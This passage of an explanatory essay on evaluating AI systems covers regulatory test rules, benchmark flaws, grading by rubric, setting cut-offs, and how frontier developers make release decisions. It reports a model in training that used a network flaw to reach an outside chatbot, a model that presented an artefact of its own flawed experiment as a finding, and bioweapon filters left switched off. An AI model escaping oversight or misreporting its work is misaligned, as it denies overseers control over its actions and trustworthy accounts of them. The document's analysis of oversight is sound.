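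Using a poor process as the benchmark also allows a low pass mark. If the duty nurse had found only 60 of the 100, the rule would permit a pass mark of 60%, although the draft does not prevent the expert from setting a higher one.

### Choosing and protecting the test data

PIC/S wants test data to represent the whole range of the intended use, including every subgroup and both common and rare variations, with enough cases in each subgroup for the results to be statistically meaningful. Small subgroups make this difficult. Perhaps 15 of the hospital's 150 messages from people over eighty were urgent. Even if the team put all 15 into the test, leaving none for training, and the model found every one, the true detection rate for that group could still be as low as 82% (the lower 95% confidence limit, 0.05^(1/15)). To show a rate above 95% with the same confidence, the team would need at least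 59 urgent messages from that group, and the model would have to find all 59.

The labels need a very high degree of correctness, which the manufacturer can achieve by having several experts verify them independently. The manufacturer must justify any item it removes from the test set. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test data or labels.

Annex 22 is strictest about who may see the test data. A manufacturer can collect the data after training or set it aside beforehand. If it sets the data aside, anyone who develops or trains the model must never have had access to it. The data stays in one place, with no copies, and a log shows who opened or changed it. The manufacturer also records which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

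Suppose a model truly finds 93% of urgent messages and must find 95 out of 100 to pass. It will pass by luck about 29% of the time. If the team tries four equally good versions, each on a fresh set of messages, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. Reusing the same messages would make the four results more alike and lower that figure, but the developers could also learn from each failure what the test contains. An approver who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the model is good or the team kept trying until one version passed, so a count of earlier attempts would help.

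Staff who have seen the test data should not work on training the same model. In an organisation too small for this separation, someone who may have seen the data can still work on training, but only when paired with a colleague who has not. NIST's advice on separating roles has no such fallback for small organisations. A hospital with one data scientist could have a nurse or an IT colleague sit in, though that colleague would need to understand enough to notice a problem.

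The expert also helps to write a test plan, which someone approves before the test begins. It contains the metrics, the criteria, a script of every step and the method of calculation. As part of approving the results, a reviewer looks at which features of the data drove the model's decisions. This could catch a model that had learned to treat messages sent at night as urgent, whatever they contained. The draft also suggests that a model might return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. For the hospital, this would create a third group of messages for a nurse to read.

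The clause on failed tests is softer than the rest. If a model fails to meet its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should document the failure, investigate it and "fully" justify it. The draft doesn't require the model to stay out of use after a failure, and it doesn't specify who must find the justification convincing. A later clause similarly calls for an evaluation of whether to retest after any change to the model, the system or the process, and a decision not to retest needs a justification.

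### When an operator's check replaces part of the test

When a model only advises and a person makes the decision, Annex 22 lets the manufacturer test the model less, on certain conditions. The description of intended use must include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer must monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the review. A person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model.

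This trade-off makes sense if the operator catches errors. Suppose the hospital's model finds 90% of urgent messages, and a nurse reads the slow queue. If she notices half of the urgent messages there, together they find 95%. If she notices one in ten, they find 91%. The combined rate depends on how many she notices, which the test of the model didn't measure. Such checks can achieve little, as when doctors reviewed the risk scores in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

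The draft requires records of the review but doesn't list what they must contain. A log that shows only "reviewed" and a time would probably satisfy a lenient inspector. The hospital would learn much more by recording the model's score, the nurse's own verdict and whether she changed the outcome. Even then, complete agreement across 1,000 cases could mean that the model is excellent or that the nurse has stopped reading.

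### Whether the EU has adopted it

The EU has not adopted Annex 22. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the consultation on the July 2025 draft as closed. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' guide for the industry, *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still treated the text as a consultation draft.

The exclusion of generative AI is the part most likely to change. Many respondents wanted guidance based on the risk of each use rather than bans on particular technologies, according to GMP-Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion and arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert input.

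If the final version covers language models, other clauses will need work too. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each test item needs several runs, and somebody has to choose how many. Its answers are also free text, which software can't simply compare with a label. China already has a pass mark for this kind of text.

### China's output test

GB/T 45654, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90% of the answers sampled from a generative AI service to contain none of the 31 kinds of risk that the standard lists. The service must also refuse plainly extreme questions and answer all others, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The standard calls for accuracy and usefulness too but sets no figures for them.

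The procedure is in an appendix of reference methods. The standard builds on a technical document of February 2024, which indicates the procedure's scale. That document required providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every risk and to update it monthly. An assessor drew at least 1,000 questions at random, and people, keyword searches or a classification model checked the answers. The pass mark was 90% for each method. Human checkers decided, yes or no, whether an answer contained any of the risks. The document had no rule for cases where two checkers disagreed. Separate question banks tested refusals. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

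A sample of 1,000 is large enough to be informative, since a model whose true rate is 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. The test's weakness is that it averages results across risks. If the questions are spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32, so a model could fail every question on three of them and still pass with about 97 bad answers. Annex 22 sets no fixed number, but its separate criteria for subgroups could prevent this.

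The two texts differ most on who may see the test. GB/T 45654 suggests, as one measure for training a safe model, that the developer use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model before testing it again. This is reasonable, but if the output test draws on the same bank, a good result may show only that the model has learned those questions.

| | Draft Annex 22 | Output test of GB/T 45654 |
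|---|---|---|
| What to test | The full range of inputs, with subgroups | Answers to questions meant to draw out 31 kinds of risk |
| Correct answer | A label that experts, equipment or laboratory tests have verified | An answer free of all 31 risks |
| Pass mark | The process expert sets it, no lower than the process replaced | 90% of sampled answers |
| Who may see the test data | Nobody who trains the model, with an exception for small organisations | Developers may use a bank of test questions to improve the model |

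### Tests that people wrote, checked and still got wrong

Code should be easier to grade than prose, because software can run it and check whether it works. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems released in 2023, takes this approach. Each problem comes from a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, but not the tests used for grading, and writes a change. The grader then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that check whether the change broke anything else.

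People wrote all of these tests, and many were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems. Each developer first had to pass an entry test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers separately rated every problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A problem was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure, which eliminated 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

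For more than a year, developers reported scores on this test when they announced their models. OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%.

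In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, while its tests also covered two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time.

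All of this had passed three careful reviewers and a strict rule. Reviewers who see a description next to its tests may struggle to imagine other correct solutions. The 2026 auditors had an advantage because they started from problems that a strong model kept failing.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word. The problems and their fixes are public, so access logs can't keep them out of training data.

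OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the newer set's 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. Five engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be. The engineers reported overly lenient tests more than twice as often as the agents (9.4% of the set, against 4.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 problems in the same way, so the true share could be higher.

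### Passing the tests and being fit to use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how often lenient tests let bad work pass. In open-source software, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. They care whether the change works, and also whether other people can read and maintain it.

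In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Its work passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and found none fit to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The agent's work was still useful, since the researchers estimated that a person could repair these four in an average of 26 minutes each, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each task in the full set.

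Four pull requests are too few to conclude much from, and METR's researchers didn't maintain those projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a better study. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. METR didn't tell them who wrote each one. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

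METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since standards change over time, but the figure shows how much a verdict can depend on the reviewer. Without this comparison, readers might have blamed the models for every rejection of a model-written change.

To allow for this, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style and project standards, but in others the change broke different code or failed to solve the problem.

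The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because a human programmer usually gets comments and a second attempt, but it also favored them because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The method will probably still be useful when these results are out of date. Any team can take a sample of work that passed its automatic test, mix in human work for comparison, and have experts judge it all without telling them who produced it.

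METR's maintainers reviewed failed work on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, while OpenAI's audit found unfair tests throughout its sample. But the two groups of problems were different. Older models fail many problems for reasons other than unfair tests, and OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing. The same test can also reject valid code over a function's name and accept code that would be hard to maintain.

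### Rubrics, and how far experts agree

Suppose the hospital later wants a language model to draft replies to patients. There is no label to compare a reply with, and "is this a good reply?" is too vague for two nurses to answer the same way. A rubric breaks the question into a list of criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met.

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is one of the largest examples. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful behaviour. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum it could earn.

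The weights contain as much judgement as the criteria. Take an invented message from a woman who asks whether she can use ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or interact with her tablets | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Asks which tablets she takes | +5 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
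| Recommends a dose without knowing her tablets | −7 | Not met | Met |
| Score out of 16 | | 8 (50%) | 9 (56%) |

Reply B wins, although it tells her to take a drug that may be dangerous for her. A pharmacist might want any reply that recommends a premature dose to fail outright, whatever else it gets right. Adding up points won't ensure that unless the penalty is very large. The hospital should decide which criteria are compulsory before it sees any scores, for the same reason that Annex 22 calls for the pass mark to be set in advance.

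Physicians also disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. Arora and colleagues had physicians grade the same replies on a smaller set of 34 criteria that several physicians had endorsed, such as whether a reply sends a patient to emergency care when necessary. Pairs agreed roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion, where chance alone would give about 50%. So experts who have explained their criteria in a rubric can still disagree about whether a reply meets them.

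Averaging over thousands of criteria evens out much of the disagreement between graders, and a comparison between two models can still be sound if that disagreement doesn't favour either one. A verdict on a single reply is much less reliable. HealthBench uses a model for routine grading, which also raises the question of whose judgement that model copies.

### Grading real work by hand

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People used rubrics to grade the results against the standard they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best two models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

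A score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report contained a finding, but a person who understood the experiment could see that the finding was an artefact of the setup. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a staff member had submitted it.

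The next round, in November, included two newer models that roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded it, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

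The 17-point gap comes from one organisation's tasks and its idea of good work, so another employer might find a smaller gap or even the opposite order. But the two models' tie on the index would not have helped anyone choosing between them for research work at Epoch. In both rounds, the graders would have had to use the work themselves, which is probably why they noticed things like a cluttered chart.

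Grading of this kind takes too long for any team to do it for every output. The hospital could still ask two nurses to spend a day or so reading 100 messages that its model sorted correctly according to the labels, mixed with 100 that a colleague had sorted, and to mark the decisions they would have been unhappy to act on. If they objected to several of the model's "correct" decisions, the team would know to recheck the labelling guide before debating whether 95% was enough.

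## Interpreting results and deciding on release

The hospital has run its test on 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent, and the team can count the misses and false alarms at any cut-off. Repeating the test would not help the team with its remaining tasks of picking a cut-off, working out whether the model really serves some patients worse than others, and deciding whether to use it.

### Where to set the cut-off

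The operating point is the score above which a message goes to the fast queue. Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the hospital flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the message may turn out to be harmless. If it leaves the message in the slow queue, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when

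(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Someone has to judge how much worse a missed urgent message is than a false alarm. If they decide it is 19 times as bad, the cut-off for flagging a message is a probability of 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out a more general version of this rule in 2001.

Few people can say offhand how many times worse one error is than another. It is easier to say how many harmless messages a nurse should read straight away to find one additional urgent message. An answer of 19 gives a cut-off of 0.05, and an answer of 4 gives 0.2. If a team never asks, its software will often default to a cut-off of 0.5, which treats leaving a heart attack until Monday as no worse than wasting two minutes of a nurse's time.

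The hospital can also use the ratio to rank the two settings it has been considering. The first misses 5 urgent messages and raises 200 false alarms. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 19 gives a total of 295. The second misses 2 and raises 500, for a worse total of 538. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

On a similar set of messages, the duty nurse had 8 misses and 30 false alarms. If a miss counts as 19 false alarms, her total is 182, which is lower than the model's at either setting. The model's first setting does better than she does only if a miss counts as more than about 57 false alarms. These totals leave out the time she spent reading the 878 messages she did not pick. The case for the model depends on how the hospital values that time, and somebody should notice this before release.

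The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty of the messages that score 0.05 really is urgent. Teams often break calibration without noticing. Suppose the hospital trained its model on equal numbers of urgent and harmless messages, although only one message in ten is urgent in practice. A score of 0.05 would then correspond to a true probability of about 0.6%, and the right cut-off would be about 0.32. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. On a night with one nurse on duty, the two-hundredth false alarm may delay care for a patient in danger, so the hospital might need a different cut-off for nights.

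The data scientist can do these calculations but should not choose the ratio of 19. The errors affect patients and nurses, so the choice belongs to someone accountable for both, such as the head of nursing, after hearing from patients and the nurses who work the queue. Like the acceptance criteria, the ratio should be written down before anyone sees the results, and the patient safety committee should be able to reopen it. Even if nobody recorded the ratio, a reviewer can work it out from the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.2 means the team has treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer can ask whether anyone at the hospital agrees with that weighting.

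### How far the analyst's choices move a result

The test also seems to show that the model finds 95% of urgent messages from fluent English writers and 88% from patients who need an interpreter. Before the hospital acts on that gap, it should know how the analyst calculated it. Some patients wrote several times about the same problem, and the analyst could count every message or only one per patient. The nurses also disagreed about some messages, and the analyst could follow the majority or treat a single vote for "urgent" as enough. With invented counts, the same model and the same scores give four answers:

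| Messages counted | What makes a message urgent | Fluent writers | Patients who need an interpreter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Majority of nurses | 190 of 200 (95%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 7 points |
| One per patient | Majority of nurses | 171 of 180 (95%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | None |
| All | Any nurse | 207 of 225 (92%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 points |
| One per patient | Any nurse | 184 of 200 (92%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 8 points |

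All four are defensible. The hospital might count one message per patient to learn how many people the model fails, or count every message if each delayed answer does harm. But an analyst who reports only the second row can truthfully say there is no gap.

Multiverse analysis deals with this by running the study under every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed it for psychology in 2016. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to the fairness of machine learning systems. They first list the decisions involved in designing and evaluating a system, including those people make without noticing, such as how to code a variable or where to set the classification threshold. They then build a version of the system for each combination and record how accurate and fair it is.

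In a case study on predicting who has public health insurance, the same model received vastly different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated. A dishonest developer could therefore make a discriminating model look fair without changing it. Honest developers can do the same by accident if they stop at the first analysis that looks reasonable.

One weakness of the method is that somebody has to decide which choices are defensible. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations, and if half of the options are poor, the spread of results is not very informative. The share of combinations that show a gap is also not the probability that the gap is real. In a 2025 follow-up, Simson, Draxler, Mehr and Kern asked members of the public about such choices through a citizen science platform and used the answers to narrow the set. The hospital could similarly consult a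 few patients and nurses, who may have firm views on whether a second unanswered message counts as a second failure.

### What an expert adds, and how an explanation misleads

Suppose the hospital settles on the first row of the table. The gap of 7 points is based on only 50 messages from patients who need an interpreter, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 17 points. So the gap could be due to chance, or the true gap could be more than twice as large. A bigger sample would narrow the interval but would not show what caused the gap.

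A senior nurse could learn more by reading the six messages that the model missed. She might find that four are follow-ups, such as "same as yesterday but worse", from patients whom the hospital's first reply had confused, while fluent writers tended to repeat their symptoms when they wrote again. A data scientist who saw only the percentages would probably have collected more messages from patients with little English. The nurse could suggest an easier fix, showing the model the earlier message too, and could also recommend that the hospital write clearer replies.

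Experts can also recognise when a model has learned a pattern that is true of the records but dangerous to act on. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and had learned that asthma lowered it. Doctors could explain that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients most in need of care. The researchers caught the problem because one of their models had readable rules.

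Many models have no readable rules, so developers add explanations afterwards, for example by highlighting the words or the parts of an image that most affected the output. Jabbour and colleagues tested in 2023 whether such explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with highlighted X-rays. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that chance could explain.

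These were trained clinicians working in their own field, with the explanation in front of them. The likely problem is that readers find their own reasons to agree with a highlight. If the hospital's model flags a message and highlights "tight chest", the nurse will supply the medical reasoning herself and attribute it to the model, even if the model gives high scores to nearly everything that arrives at night. The team can check whether the time affects the score by changing the time on the message and running it again. If the score drops, the highlighted words don't fully explain it.

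### When tests no longer settle the question

The companies that build the most capable AI models face a harder version of the hospital's problem, because they have no labelled examples to check against when they assess whether a model could help someone make a new weapon or could take over a researcher's job. They set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test for them, but models keep scoring at the top of these tests. After that, a low-risk verdict depends on someone's interpretation of other evidence.

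Anthropic used to define one of its thresholds as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests for this ability. It relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the model was below the threshold. It ran similar surveys for the previous model and the next one.

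| Model | Staff who answered | What Anthropic asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users of its coding tool | Could the model fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job? | Nobody thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools built around it? | Nobody thought so |
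| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Could it replace one already, or within three months? | 1 thought it already could, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

It was reasonable to ask these people because they used the models every day and could notice failings that a short test would miss, such as losing track of a project over several weeks. But the samples are tiny, and the respondents worked for the company whose product they were judging. "Replace" is also vague, since respondents may picture anything from a colleague who never needs help to one who needs a lot.

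Anthropic wrote that the numbers in the April survey would probably have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such a discussion can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also let an employer talk its staff out of an inconvenient answer, and a reader who sees only the final count can't tell which happened. Publishing the first answers next to the revised ones would help, as would fixing in advance how many people have to answer yes for the model to count as over the threshold.

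Staff estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. In the survey for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports the model's tests and risks, the median respondent reported a gain of 100% and the mean was 220%, so a few people must have reported very large gains. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's sense of how fast they are working.

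By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability no longer distinguished between its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's periodic report on the risks its models pose. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

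METR then spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The hospital's table raised the same problem, with much lower stakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

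The two organisations also judged Anthropic's early warning threshold differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If two careful readers of the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, it no longer works as a rule.

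Other recent verdicts are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company found it much harder than before to judge whether these models, released in June, had reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its verdict on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had rated a very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This shortcut is sensible, but it makes the verdict on Opus 5 depend on the earlier verdict being right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that by September the company had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain.

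Judgements can also rest on claims that turn out to be false. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges, in a system its contractors used. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Nobody could have found the error by reading the February argument more closely, because one of its premises was that the filters were on.

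OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its rules. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. "Many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, and to its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter reading for its own model.

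### Safety cases and the decision to release

Some developers now write the argument for releasing a model as a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines this as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. The developer divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The hospital's main claim might be that the model will not delay more urgent messages than the duty nurse did. The smaller claims would be that the test messages resemble next month's, that the labels are right, that the scores are calibrated and that enough nurses will be on duty to answer the messages the model flags. A critic can then challenge one claim without rejecting the whole argument, and the team can see that it has no evidence for the claim about staffing.

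The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this claim with four smaller ones, rating the problem "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. No formula combines these ratings into "very unlikely", so a reader has to judge how far the four arguments could fail together. Setting out the claims separately at least lets readers see which ones they dispute.

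OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It still wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the steps between training and release. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese-language news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives the details.

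- During research, OpenAI trains the model without internet access and monitors all its output, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour.
- Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round security limits. Others replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave.
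- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or hold back a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes who makes this decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so these groups have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

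OpenAI has turned one such judgement into a rule. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Such a rule suits an event that should never happen, but a release decision involves weighing too many things for a rule to replace it.

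Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model. They share the decision and their reasons with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, before the company goes ahead. The company has since changed how it governs and reviews its risk reports, and it now also reviews a model before staff use it internally.

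The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a review takes place | Before staff use and before public release | Before staff use and before public release | Before public launch, and before some internal use, once a model reaches a critical level |
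| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can object | The advisory group and the board committee; any employee can propose that an incident be made public | Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously; the Trust can ask for an outside review | The bodies that review the safety case |
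| What the company publishes | System cards, some incident reports | System cards, redacted risk reports | Model cards, safety framework reports |

An organisation can release a system on different terms to different users. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in two forms and gave general users the one with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The hospital could likewise start with one clinic, keep a nurse reading the slow queue for a month, and state beforehand which result would end the trial.

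### Developers as judges of their own products

Everyone in the "who decides" row works for the company that wants to sell the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, criticizes letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It contrasts them with weapons makers, whose factories have Pentagon inspectors on site while work is under way. It proposes that the government define hazard levels and that independent examiners check the safeguards from inside the companies.

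Internal objectors can make up for some of this, but only if objecting is safe. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They say that they had acted within the company's norms, and that the way it handled the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI may see the events quite differently. Whoever is right, the three are making a modest request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

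The companies reply that they are letting outsiders examine their models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules and California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. A practical argument for the companies' position is that they know their models best, and the methods are so new that a regulator who fixed them today might choose the wrong ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk. The institute offers to help develop better ones without seeking to impose them.

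Critics doubt that the access is deep enough. OpenAI's chief executive had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Researchers told NPR that the assessors had narrow remits and could not read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed able to interview staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

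The record so far suggests that outside review is worth having even on these terms. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, a criticism that an internal reviewer might have hesitated to write. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

But the company under review still controls much of what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of research speed, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also held a right of veto over a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report*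 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Some of those redactions may be justified, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors, but that does not justify withholding the criteria for judging test results. Before it tests a model, a developer could publish which findings would lead it to delay the release and who outside the company will see the full evidence. This would reveal no technical secrets and would let outsiders check whether the company had followed its own criteria.

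## Handing a judgement to a model under a human check

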